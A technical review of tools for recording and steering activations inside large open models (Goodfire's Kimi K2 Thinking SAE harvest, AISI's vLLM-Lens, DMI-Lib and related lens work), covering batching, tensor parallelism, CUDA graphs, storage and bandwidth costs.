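Goodfire released SAEs for DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and has since trained one for the even larger Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire's February 2026 post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of the model.

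According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model has a trillion parameters in 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide. Each token uses only 32 billion of the parameters, because each mixture-of-experts layer sends it to 8 of 384 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Moonshot AI stores the experts' weights at four bits per number, but the model still takes up most of an eight-GPU server.

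### How a fast engine breaks a simple hook

Goodfire ran the model in SGLang, an open-source inference engine, and changed as little of its code as possible. A researcher might instead attach an ordinary PyTorch hook to one layer in SGLang, then submit three documents of 300, 1,200 and 500 tokens.

The first problem is continuous batching, in which the engine adds new requests to the batch whenever there is room. During prefill, SGLang joins the tokens of unrelated requests into one long list. The hook receives a table with 2,000 rows and 7,168 columns, with nothing to mark where one document ends and the next begins. Attention isn't affected, because the engine stops tokens from attending to other documents, but code written for one entry per document will fail or mix the documents up.

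To limit memory use, SGLang splits long documents into pieces and processes each piece in its own forward pass, a technique called chunked prefill. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per piece, a 20,000-token document takes three passes, and the hook runs three times. The first vector from the third pass belongs to the document's 16,385th token, but a hook that counts from the start of each pass would assign it to the first token.

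Tensor parallelism splits the layer across all eight GPUs. Before the GPUs combine their results, each one typically holds only a partial sum. Saving this partial sum by mistake is easy to miss, because the vector can have the right length but the wrong values. After the GPUs combine their results, all eight hold the same vector, so a hook on every GPU would save it eight times.

The last obstacle is CUDA graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's GPU software. Normally, Python code tells the GPU to start each operation, which takes a little time. With a CUDA graph, the engine records a sequence of operations once, then replays it with a single command. The replay skips the Python code, including any hook, so the hook runs only during the recording. The recording can include an operation that copies activations, but the replay can't apply a Python rule such as "save only this user's tokens".

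### Saving one copy, during prefill only

Goodfire avoided the last two problems with two simplifications. One was to capture the residual stream just after the MLP's output had been added. By then the GPUs have combined their results, so each has the complete vector and the engine needs no extra code to assemble it.

This choice limits what researchers can do with the data. For example, they can't use it to train transcoders. Goodfire's own research has since moved towards values that this harvest did not record. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies individual neurons inside the MLPs.

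The other simplification was to skip decode. Goodfire prepared all the text beforehand, including answers a model had already generated, and ran it through K2 Thinking as a prompt. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of how reasoning models decide to use tools, uses the same method. It works because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text can't change its activations. A single pass over a finished answer should give the same vectors the model computed while writing it.

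In practice the match is close but not exact. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) generated text with vLLM, reran it in Transformers, a standard research library, and found that token probabilities differed slightly but significantly. Such small differences probably matter little for an SAE that learns from billions of tokens, but they could matter more to someone investigating why a model made one particular choice.

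Goodfire saw little reason to support CUDA graphs, which reduce the time needed to start operations, because its harvesting didn't involve decode. That time is a large share of the total in decode but not in prefill, where each operation handles thousands of tokens. But *SpecForge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for training small models that speed up large ones, lists CUDA graphs among the optimisations critical for fast prefill too. Goodfire doesn't report a test with CUDA graphs on, so it may have given up some speed. DMI-Lib, a tool for recording activations while a model serves users, can capture activations with CUDA graphs enabled.

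### From the GPU to the disk

At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer produces about 200 megabytes of activations per second on each server. The connection between a GPU and the CPU can carry far more than that. The danger is that the GPUs stop and wait for each transfer, so Goodfire let the model, the transfers and the disk run at their own speeds. The vector for one token of the 20,000-token document takes this route:

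1. When the layer finishes, the GPU copies the batch's vectors into a staging buffer, a part of its own memory set aside in advance. This copy is fast, and the model can continue to the next layer without waiting for the data to leave the GPU.
2. The engine adds a small record to a queue in CPU memory. The record says where the vectors are and which requests they came from, and includes a CUDA event, which signals when the copy is complete.
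3. A separate thread waits for the signal, then copies the vectors into pinned memory. This is CPU memory that the operating system can't move, so the GPU can send data to it directly.
4. Another thread splits the batch back into documents, labels each vector, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

The labels record provenance, meaning which token of which document each vector came from. They contain a document ID, a chunk number and a position. To find the position, the last thread has to undo both the batching and the chunking. If $r$ is the vector's row in the batch, $o$ the row where this document's chunk begins, and $c$ the number of the document's tokens in earlier chunks, the position is

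$$p = c + (r - o).$$

Suppose the third chunk follows 900 tokens from another document, and our vector is in row 1,000, counting from zero. Its position is $16{,}384 + (1{,}000 - 900) = 16{,}484$.

SGLang makes this harder because some of its internal fields, such as the one for sequence lengths, mean different things in prefill and decode. A mistake might go unnoticed for a long time, because SAE training doesn't use the vectors' labels and would work just as well if they were wrong. But researchers who looked up the text that most activates a feature would see the wrong words.

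### Checking the speed

Ten servers at 14,000 tokens per second each would process 3 billion tokens in just under six hours, as Goodfire says. Goodfire also says that a rate of 100 tokens per second would take over a year, but it would take 347 days. It says that "a more naive approach on the same hardware" would take nearly a week, which implies around 500 tokens per second per server. The table includes costs, calculated at the \$3 per GPU-hour used earlier.

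| Method | Tokens per second | Time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's system, ten servers | 140,000 | 6 hours | 476 | \$1,400 |
| "More naive approach", ten servers | about 5,000 | 1 week | 13,440 | \$40,000 |
| 100 tokens per second, one server | 100 | 347 days | 66,667 | \$200,000 |

The engineering therefore made the harvest 28 or 140 times cheaper, depending on the comparison. Both numbers are rough because Goodfire doesn't describe the naive approach or say whether it measured that approach's speed. They also include speed gains that come from SGLang itself rather than from Goodfire's code. Comparing SGLang with and without activation capture would be a fairer test of the new code, but the post doesn't report that comparison.

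The six hours also don't include the time it took to generate the model's answers. Generating them requires decoding, which is much slower, and the post doesn't say how many of the 3 billion tokens a model wrote.

Goodfire's system may still be able to run faster. Processing 14,000 tokens per second with 32 billion active parameters takes about 0.9 quadrillion operations per second, roughly 11% of the peak rate of eight H100 GPUs. Something other than arithmetic, perhaps communication between the GPUs, probably limited the speed.

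### Why one layer and not 61

At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer take up

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \approx 4.3 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes},$$

or 43 terabytes. Goodfire reports about 33 terabytes after compression, a saving of just under a quarter. All 61 layers would take up 2.6 petabytes uncompressed, or 2 petabytes with the same compression.

Goodfire calls the harvest an initial pass and doesn't explain why it used a single layer, but storage is a likely reason. Saving activations from every layer would need no extra forward passes, since the model already computes them. But each server would have to write 12 gigabytes per second instead of 0.2, and most single disks can't write that fast. At \$20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about \$40,000 a month instead of \$660. Two weeks of storage would cost more than ten times as much as the GPU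 time for the whole harvest.

Google DeepMind stored 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, so a company with enough disks could keep activations from every layer. A smaller company could save activations for fewer tokens. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) trained SAEs with about a million features on three layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and kept only 512 activations from each document. This was meant to make each training batch more varied, but it also lets the same disk space cover more documents.

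Repeating data during training could save even more storage. Koriagin and colleagues needed 80 million different activations for an SAE with about 64,000 features. If that were also enough for K2 Thinking, activations from all 61 layers would fit in 70 terabytes, about twice what Goodfire used for one layer. But their result comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, so applying it to K2 Thinking is a big extrapolation.

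### Slang in the chain of thought

Goodfire trained an SAE on the harvested activations and found features it could use for steering. Mark Bissell of Goodfire had shown an early version three weeks before the post, in the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Bissell asked Kimi K2 to find out why a large codebase was slow, then amplified feature 43205 while the model was working. The model soon began using Gen Z slang in both its chain of thought and its answers, but it could still call tools. Bissell said that other features made the model more concise or changed which programming languages it used.

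The demonstration proves that a trillion-parameter model can be steered during a conversation. But Bissell also called it "pretty fragile behind the scenes", and Goodfire has published very little evidence of how well it works. The post gives no dictionary size, reconstruction error or share of dead features, so outsiders can't tell whether 3 billion tokens were enough. OpenAI used 40 billion for its largest GPT-4 SAE. Goodfire also doesn't report whether steering made the model worse at coding or how much it slowed generation. According to the podcast's summary, the slang feature was active at several layers, but the post describes harvesting activations from one. Goodfire may have added the same direction at several layers or trained more SAEs, but it doesn't say.

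Goodfire argues in the post that steering can change the model's reasoning as well as its answer, which prompting generally can't do. It doesn't test this by prompting the model to think in slang. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in the same interview that steering with the company's first public tool had been less effective than prompting or fine-tuning. Deng also said that probes trained on raw activations often detected hallucinations and harmful intent better than classifiers built on SAE features. A team that already knows what it wants to detect may therefore not need billions of tokens.

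Goodfire's earlier work on DeepSeek R1 is another reason to want measurements. Goodfire reported in 2025 that steering R1 failed from the first token of its reasoning and worked only after the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". With some features, steering too strongly returned R1 to its normal behaviour, and the text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire had not checked how common this was, and it doesn't say whether K2 Thinking behaves the same way.

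The post also doesn't cover the SGLang changes for steering. Steering happens during decode, so it needs more than the harvesting code. A shared server would also have to apply each user's steering only to that user's requests, as the research tool vLLM-Lens does.

### Later harvests from models of this size

Other researchers have since saved activations from every layer of a trillion-parameter model by recording far fewer tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied whether models can reason silently while reading meaningless filler. The researchers asked Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put a row of dots or a counting sequence before the answer. Kimi K2's accuracy on these sums rose from 27% to about 35% with 50 counting tokens.

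To see what the models were computing, the researchers used each model's final matrix to convert the activations at each filler token into scores for words and numbers. In 74% of the Kimi K2 examples with correct answers, both atomic numbers were among the top two numbers. Another language model, given a longer list of candidates, identified both in 90%. The atomic numbers appeared at different tokens and layers from their sum, which activations from a single layer would not have shown.

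The saved activations for both models came to about 1 terabyte. Saving all 61 layers takes 874 kilobytes per token, so a terabyte can hold activations for only about a million tokens, compared with 3 billion in Goodfire's harvest.

The largest harvests now serve a commercial purpose, speeding up text generation through speculative decoding. A small draft model, trained on the large model's activations, predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* describes a run on Kimi K2.5, K2 Thinking's successor, that took 1,500 H200 GPU-hours and used four vectors for each of 6 billion tokens. Those vectors come to 344 terabytes, eight times Goodfire's uncompressed total, but the system never wrote them to disk. One group of GPUs ran Kimi and sent the activations over the network to another group, which trained the draft model. An SAE could be trained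 the same way.

Open models have also grown. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI, its 93 layers are as wide as K2 Thinking's, so one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens would still take up 43 terabytes, and all the layers' would take up 4 petabytes. Computing the activations would take about three times as much computation as for K2 Thinking, because each token uses 104 billion parameters.

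*Kimi-K3 DSpark*, a draft model for K3, used activations from five layers. Training took about 1,104 GPU-hours, with 32 GPUs running K3 and eight training the draft model. K3 changes how layers pass information forward, and according to the draft model's documentation, activations from the wrong point in a layer will not work. Even capturing activations at the end of a layer therefore requires some adjustment for each new model design.

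Because of this demand, other groups no longer have to build everything that Goodfire built. LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* (2026) includes an open patch that captures activations in SGLang and, like Goodfire's system, keeps the large tensors separate from the small records that describe them. vLLM's *multi node training* describes similar tools, which can save activations to files or stream them to another server.

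## vLLM-Lens: experiments on models spread over many GPUs

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released vLLM-Lens. It is an open-source plugin for reading and steering a model inside the vLLM engine while the model generates text. Alan Cooney developed it, building on an idea by Sid Black.

The plugin replaces a two-stage workflow. Researchers who wanted to question a model and run a lie-detection probe on it would generate the conversations in vLLM. They would then reload the model in Hugging Face Transformers, the standard research library, and run the finished text through it to collect activations. Transformers is roughly ten times slower than vLLM and needs more memory. The probe's score also arrives only after the conversation has ended, which makes it awkward to choose the next question based on the score. AISI's developers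 wanted to study very large open models, partly because some behaviours had appeared only in those. Existing tools either didn't support models of that size or were too slow.

### Sorting a mixed batch

Researchers using vLLM-Lens send the prompt together with a list of layers whose activations they want to save, or vectors they want to add (see the examples on Cooney's package page, *vLLM-lens*, 2026). vLLM usually runs one worker process per GPU, and the plugin attaches ordinary PyTorch hooks to these processes.

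The difficulty is that vLLM, like SGLang, mixes tokens from many requests in each forward pass. Suppose Ana wants the layer 20 activations for a 500-token prompt, Ben is steering a conversation already under way, and Chloe is chatting with the unmodified model. The table shows which rows of the layer's output belong to each user in two successive passes.

| Request | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
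| Ana: save layer 20 | rows 0–499 | row 0 |
| Ben: add a steering vector | row 500 | finished |
| Chloe: no changes | row 501 | row 1 |

If another user's 600-token prompt joined in the third pass, row 500 would belong to that prompt. A hook that kept adding Ben's vector to row 500 would then steer the other user's request.

vLLM already records where each request's rows begin and which request they belong to. At every pass, the plugin reads these records, copies Ana's rows, adds Ben's vector to Ben's row and leaves Chloe's alone. Goodfire could leave the sorting until after the activations had left the GPU, because its harvest only read them. Steering has to change the right rows before the next layer runs.

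Some experiments also need to know where a token is in its own conversation. Khatri (2026) describes how *Undercurrent*, a library for running probes on live traffic, finds this position with the same arithmetic as Goodfire's harvest. If the position, counting from zero, is at least the number of tokens in the prompt, the model generated the token. A probe can then read only the answer.

### Steering on every GPU, reading on one

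With tensor parallelism, every GPU uses its own copy of the residual stream to compute its share of the next layer, so vLLM-Lens has to apply steering to every copy. If it changed the copy on only one of four GPUs, the other three would compute their shares from the original vector, so about three-quarters of the attention heads would miss the intervention and the four copies would no longer match. Reading activations requires only one copy, so the plugin saves them only on the first GPU of each group.

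The saved vectors go to CPU memory, where the plugin compresses them without loss. When the answer is complete, the plugin collects the vectors from the processes that hold the requested layers, which pipeline parallelism may have placed on different servers. vLLM sometimes runs a few tokens past the end of an answer, so the plugin removes the extra vectors before returning the rest with the text. The vectors from one layer of Kimi K2.5 for a 1,000-token conversation take up about 14 megabytes before compression.

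### Asking one copy of a model about its own activations

One of Cooney's examples uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It takes two requests:

1. The researcher sends a conversation to the model, asks for a single token of output and gets back the residual stream at the chosen layers.
2. The researcher sends a question with a placeholder token in it, and uses steering to put one of the saved vectors at that position. This request also switches on an adapter, a small set of extra weights that turns the model into the oracle. The oracle answers in up to 50 tokens of ordinary text.

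vLLM can apply an adapter to some requests and not others, so the same loaded copy serves as both the subject and the oracle. Both kinds of request can even be in the same batch. For a trillion-parameter model, avoiding a second copy saves at least a server.

The plugin also works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework. A researcher can add a probe to an existing behavioural test as another way to score the answers.

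### The single-GPU benchmark

AISI's developers compared vLLM-Lens with other tools on OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2022. Each tool had to generate answers to 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and save the residual stream at one layer for every token. The table gives each tool's time as a multiple of vLLM-Lens's.

| Tool | Relative time |
|---|---|
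| Plain vLLM, saving nothing | about 0.8 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Hugging Face Transformers with hooks | 8.1 |
| NNsight 0.6.3, running on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

Most of vLLM-Lens's speed comes from vLLM itself. Transformers took about ten times as long as plain vLLM, and vLLM-Lens kept most of that advantage while saving activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found almost no difference in speed between research libraries because they timed patching on 32 prompts, with no long generation for a fast engine to speed up.

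NNsight was slower than plain Transformers, which is odd because it was also running on vLLM. The vLLM-Lens developers attribute this mostly to problems that the NNsight team was already fixing. Because of those problems, the vLLM-Lens developers also had to send the prompts in batches to avoid running out of CPU memory. In a provisional test of the fixed version, NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. NNsight has had several releases since then, so the 10.6 figure is a poor guide to the current version's speed.

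The developers tried to be fair to the slower libraries by starting those based on Transformers at 512 prompts per batch and halving the number until the run fitted in memory. But they ran everything on the Isambard computing cluster, where they had also tuned vLLM-Lens, which they acknowledge could bias the results. They also think the test may understate the plugin's advantage in a real audit, where different samples in a batch need different probes or steering vectors. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

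### Three probes on Kimi K2.5 in under five minutes

A second benchmark measured how long it takes to run three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples. Each server had four H100 GPUs. Costs are calculated at \$3 per GPU-hour, as before.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time (min:s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | \$0.20 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | \$0.39 |
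| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | \$2.69 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 | \$5.72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | \$3.55 |

For the three largest models, the developers used tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between servers. Kimi has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma, but its evaluation took only a little over twice as long, using eight times as many GPUs. A researcher could change a probe and see the new results within minutes.

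This comparison includes no other tool. The developers tried NNsight's vLLM version on several servers, but it ran out of memory even with small models once there were more than about 100 samples. The times therefore show that the job is practical, but they don't measure how much faster vLLM-Lens is than an alternative or how accurate the probes were.

The costs are also a lower bound, since they exclude time when the model is loading or the GPUs are idle. Sixteen H100s cost \$48 an hour, so an idle hour costs as much as 13 runs on Kimi.

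### What a residual-stream tool can't reach

vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream. Cooney says that its speed comes "at the expense of flexibility" and recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to people who need more. Anyone who wants a hook somewhere else has to edit the plugin's source code. The developers have also planned an interface like Garçon's, which would let researchers send their own functions.

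How much this matters depends on the method. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveys 20 published methods for monitoring or steering a running model and groups them into ten types. Six of the types use only values from just after the MLP, which is roughly where vLLM-Lens attaches its hooks. The other four use values such as the attention module's output, the attention scores, or the router's choice of experts.

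A method may need more than a fixed vector, even at the right location. One of the surveyed methods compares the activation at layer 12 with a "condition" vector and, if they are similar enough, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23 of the same forward pass. In vLLM-Lens, the user sends the steering vector with the request, before the model has computed the layer 12 activation, so this method would need custom code.

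Attention scores are harder still to capture, because fast engines compute them in small blocks on the GPU chip and never write the full table to the GPU's main memory, where a hook could read it. Blum and colleagues wrote a modified attention program that also outputs every score above a threshold. The plugin that Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) built for IBM, described in *vLLM Hook v1*, uses a simpler method. It saves the queries and keys, then recomputes the scores afterwards for only the attention heads that matter.

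Both of these newer tools also work with CUDA graphs. vLLM-Lens relies on PyTorch hooks, which don't, and this may account for part of its 20% slowdown. Ko and colleagues reserve fixed areas of GPU memory and include the step that copies activations there in the recorded graph. OrigaMI also includes its operations in the graph and uses flags to turn them on or off for each request, so the engine doesn't have to record a new graph for each new experiment.

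### A vector of the right length with the wrong contents

vLLM-Lens's developers report that coding agents can add new hooks to the plugin fairly easily but struggle to reason about vLLM's internals, which are poorly documented. Khatri describes a mistake that an agent or a person could easily make.

vLLM's versions of Llama and similar models don't add the MLP's output to the residual stream at the end of the layer. They merge this addition with the next layer's normalisation, which saves a step. Each layer therefore returns two vectors, $m$ and $r$, where $m$ is the MLP's output and $r$ is the residual stream before the addition. The vector a researcher wants is

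$$h = m + r.$$

A simple hook that takes the first item gets $m$, which has the same length as $h$ and contains plausible numbers, so the code runs without error. A probe trained on the true residual stream would then produce meaningless scores, and someone might conclude that the model represents nothing about deception at that layer.

Khatri's library adds the two vectors, and stops with an error if a layer returns an unsupported type of output. It runs only on versions of vLLM that Khatri has tested it with. By default it won't run with more than one worker process, so a researcher would have to override that check to use it on the large models that vLLM-Lens was built for.

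### A logit lens on four GPUs

Brauer and colleagues applied Kimi K2's final matrix to activations from earlier layers, a technique called a logit lens. Desai, Huang and Zhu built a version for models split by tensor parallelism, using Microsoft's DeepSpeed library instead of vLLM (*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, 2026).

As the model generates each token, their system saves that token's vectors from every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It converts them into word scores only after the answer is finished, and keeps just the top few words. This saves memory because a vector is much shorter than a list of scores for the whole vocabulary. For 1,500 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, one kind of activation takes

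$$1{,}500 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.97 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 2 gigabytes, and all three take 5.9. Scores for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary would take about 31 gigabytes for each kind. Overall, Desai and colleagues report using up to 7 times less memory for activations than an earlier tool.

The vLLM-Lens paper reports speeds up to 41 times those of its reimplementation of an earlier tool. On Llama 3.1 8B with four 48-gigabyte GPUs, generating and analysing 500 tokens took 20 seconds with vLLM-Lens and 833 seconds with the reimplementation. The earlier tool reran the model once for each of the model's 32 layers, so avoiding the reruns could account for most of the difference. A researcher who was already saving every layer's activations in one pass would gain much less.

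Other results in the paper need checking. It reports the effect of steering Llama 3.1 8B at layers 35 and 62, which the model doesn't have. The caption of a speed table still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results. The basic design is sound and easy to reproduce, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figures.

The system handles one sequence at a time, which avoids sorting a mixed batch but leaves much of the hardware idle. It generated 20 to 25 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B, which is fast enough for studying a single answer in detail but would be slow for hundreds of samples. It also covers attention and MLP outputs that vLLM-Lens leaves out.

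### Hooks that fire twice

Inference engines are built for forward passes, so researchers who need gradients usually work in training code, where hooks fail in other ways. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems while training lenses for *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. A trained lens makes a small correction to an activation before applying the model's final matrix, because the plain logit lens often gives a poor picture of what early layers are doing. Training updates the lenses and leaves the model unchanged.

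Training frameworks wrap the model in extra modules, so the code first has to unwrap it to reach the layers a researcher wants to hook. They may also leave a tensor split over several GPUs, and the code then has to gather the pieces before passing them to a lens.

Gradient checkpointing makes hooks run more than once. To save memory, the framework discards most activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass, which runs the layer's code and its hook again. A hook that saves activations would store every vector twice, and one that counts tokens would double the count. Pettyjohn and colleagues set a flag during recomputation, and their hooks do nothing while it is on.

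That fix works for hooks that only read activations, but a steering hook has to make the same change in both the forward pass and the recomputation. If it added a vector only in the forward pass, the framework would calculate gradients from activations that the model never used.

The other obstacle was the size of the lenses. A full correction for a vector of width $d$ needs a matrix with $d^2$ numbers. Pettyjohn and colleagues used the product of two thin matrices instead, which cuts the parameters per lens to

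$$2dr + d, \qquad r = 64.$$

For Llama 3.3 70B, with $d = 8{,}192$, each lens has about 1 million parameters instead of 67 million. The experiment used 482 lenses, six in each of the 80 layers and two more at the ends. The lenses and their training state took up 6.1 gigabytes, while full-size lenses would have taken up 388. Training took around 1,440 GPU-hours on A100s, which is within reach of a group with access to a public supercomputer.

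They also trained 126 lenses on Llama 3.1 405B, using 96 A100s, and stopped after eight steps. The run showed that the code works at that scale, but they don't claim that the lenses were useful. Each step took about five and a half minutes to process 24,576 tokens, or 75 tokens per second across the 96 GPUs. Goodfire's harvest processed 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-GPU server, with a larger model. Goodfire wasn't training anything, but much of the gap is probably due to how the 405B model was split up. Its weights were spread over all 96 GPUs, so at every step each GPU had to fetch them piece by piece to process a single 256-token sequence.

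One of the researchers' results depended on access to attention and MLP values as well as the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, they looked for the places where lenses showed the most toxic words, then tried to reduce toxic output by changing the activations there. The types of location where lenses showed more toxicity tended to be those where changes reduced toxic output less (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.43). MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, yet changing them reduced toxic output the most.

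## DMI-Lib: recording activations while a model serves users

Goodfire harvested activations from text it had prepared in advance, and researchers who use vLLM-Lens run their own experiments, so a slow model delays only the researchers. Recording activations while customers use the model is harder because delays cost money. A tool that halves the model's speed doubles the number of GPUs a company needs for the same traffic.

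In May 2026 a group at the University of Maryland presented DMI-Lib, a library for this kind of continuous recording. It can't steer a model yet, but the project's page, *DMI*, lists steering as a planned feature.

### A ring buffer between the model and the CPU

To add a DMI-Lib hook, a researcher inserts two lines into the model's code, at any point, including the middle of a module. The hook is a GPU operation rather than a Python function, so the engine can include it in its CUDA graphs, which skip ordinary hooks. As Yu and colleagues describe it, an activation then takes this route:

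1. Before each forward pass, the CPU lists which hooks will run and which requests and tokens their data will belong to. The engine has already planned the batch, so this information is available in advance.
2. When the model reaches the hook, the GPU copies the activation into a ring buffer. This is a reserved area of GPU memory that fills from start to end and then starts again from the beginning, reusing space whose contents have already left. The GPU also writes a short note of where the activation is, in a place that the CPU can check cheaply.
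3. A separate CPU thread watches for these notes. Once enough data has built up, it copies everything to CPU memory in one batch while the model continues.
4. Other threads match the activations with the list from step 1, split them by request and send them to a database.

When Yu and colleagues replaced the GPU part with Python functions, the overhead on a decode step in Qwen3 1.7B rose from 5% to 64%. The ring takes up a little memory that could otherwise hold the KV cache. With a two-gigabyte ring, the largest batch that fitted on one H100 with Qwen3 14B fell from 124 requests to 116.

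The ring fills up if the model produces data faster than the CPU can remove it. By default, DMI-Lib then pauses the model until there is room, so no data is lost. An operator who cares more about speed can have it stop recording some requests, which the model still answers. One rule stops recording the newest requests first, because the older ones are closer to producing a complete record. Another gives priority to requests that match a pattern, such as a certain opening phrase. Both rules discard the most data when traffic is heaviest, so a researcher couldn't treat the remaining data as a random sample of the traffic.

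### What recording costs

In the main batch test, three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 chat requests on one H100. Each tool recorded seven values per layer, which took 224 to 280 hooks.

| Tool | Overhead |
|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% |
| PyTorch hooks | 34–60% |
| NNsight | 54–71% |

These figures are probably losses in throughput, since the project's page plots the batch results that way. If so, a 60% overhead means the same work takes two and a half times as long.

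The batch test used Hugging Face Transformers, which is much slower than an inference engine. In a related test with 64 requests at a time, Qwen3 4B generated only about 830 tokens per second. A model that runs slowly produces activations slowly, which makes it easier for any recording tool to keep up.

In a more relevant test of live service, Yu and colleagues ran the same models in vLLM, sent requests at random intervals and saved the hidden states of every layer. DMI-Lib's overhead averaged about 6% under moderate load. At up to 16 requests per second, it added less than 10% to the time per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, that time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, with its debugging feature on, took about twice as long per token as plain vLLM at low loads, though differences between the engines may explain some of that gap.

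The largest model tested was Qwen3 14B, with 14 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues split it over up to four GPUs, and the overhead stayed between 1.7% and 3.3%. Each GPU has its own ring and records only its own slice of an activation, and researchers join the slices later. This avoids extra communication between GPUs, so it should also work on larger systems, but nobody has published a test on a model the size of Kimi K2. In July 2026 the library supported only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families.

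### The bandwidth ceiling

However efficient the software is, every saved activation has to cross the link between the GPU and the CPU. On an H100, this link carries at most about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. If a tool saves $n$ two-byte numbers in each of $L$ layers, and the model processes $v$ tokens per second, recording can keep up only if

$$2 \times L \times n \times v \le 64 \times 10^9.$$

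Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so saving the residual stream after every layer takes 262 kilobytes per token. Suppose one H100 generates 3,000 tokens per second during decode. At half its peak speed, it could process around 30,000 tokens per second during prefill. The table gives the resulting data rates in gigabytes per second.

| What the tool saves | Per token | Decode | Prefill |
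|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 8 KB | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream, all layers | 262 KB | 0.8 | 8 |
| Eleven values in every layer | 3.1 MB | 9 | 94 |
| The same, plus attention patterns for 1,000-token prompts | 5.2 MB | 16 | 156 |

The eleven values include the queries, keys and values, the activations of the MLP's neurons, and the residual stream at two points. The link can carry all of this during decode but not during prefill, which produces 94 gigabytes per second when the link can carry only 64. A two-gigabyte ring would overflow after about 0.07 seconds, and a larger one would only overflow later. Once the ring is full, the model would have to wait for the link, and the run would take $94/64$, or about 1.5, times as long.

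Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded the system with a prefill-only job. A small set of hooks added 13% to 32% to the running time. With all 325 hooks on, including those for attention patterns, the overhead was 575% to 726%, so the job took about seven or eight times as long as normal. Ordinary PyTorch hooks had a slightly higher overhead of 807%. In a similar test, not recording some of the requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

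The ceiling should matter less for larger models. In an ordinary transformer, activation data per token grows with the number of layers times the width, while computation grows with the number of layers times the square of the width. A wider model therefore produces less data for each second of GPU time. At the speed of Goodfire's harvest, all 61 layers of Kimi K2 Thinking would produce 12 gigabytes per second, which just one of a server's eight GPUs could send.

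Storage is then the more serious limit. In the Llama example, one day of decode would produce 68 terabytes of residual-stream data. At the prices used earlier, storing it would cost about \$1,360 a month, while renting the GPU for that day costs \$72. So a company that could record everything would rarely want to keep it all.

### Attention patterns that never reach memory

Researchers use attention patterns to work out what individual attention heads do, but hooks can't read them in a fast engine, which never stores them in full. The reason is in how attention is calculated. If $s_c$ measures how well the key of token $c$ matches the current query, the attention that token receives is

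$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

FlashAttention, the standard fast method, goes through the keys in blocks and adds each block's contribution to the output immediately. It finishes summing the denominator only after the last block, and by then it has discarded the earlier scores.

DMI-Lib doesn't avoid this. Yu and colleagues used it to find two known kinds of attention head in Qwen3 0.6B, including one that attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. To find them, they had to switch to slower attention code that writes out the whole attention pattern. Their prompt had only 17 tokens, but the pattern's size grows with the square of the prompt's length.

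Blum and colleagues wrote modified attention code that keeps only scores above a threshold $\tau$. As the code goes through the keys, the sum in the denominator can only grow, so the provisional value of $p_c$ can only fall. The code can therefore safely discard any score already below the threshold and check the rest at the end. The scores for one token add up to 1, so at most $1/\tau$ scores per token can exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, a 16,000-token prompt leaves at most 1.6 million scores per head, out of 128 million. On Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of this length, the method reduced throughput by about 5%, compared with 20% for recomputing the scores. However, it would miss a head that spreads its attention thinly. If a head attends equally to 1,000 tokens, each score is 0.001, and the method records none of them.

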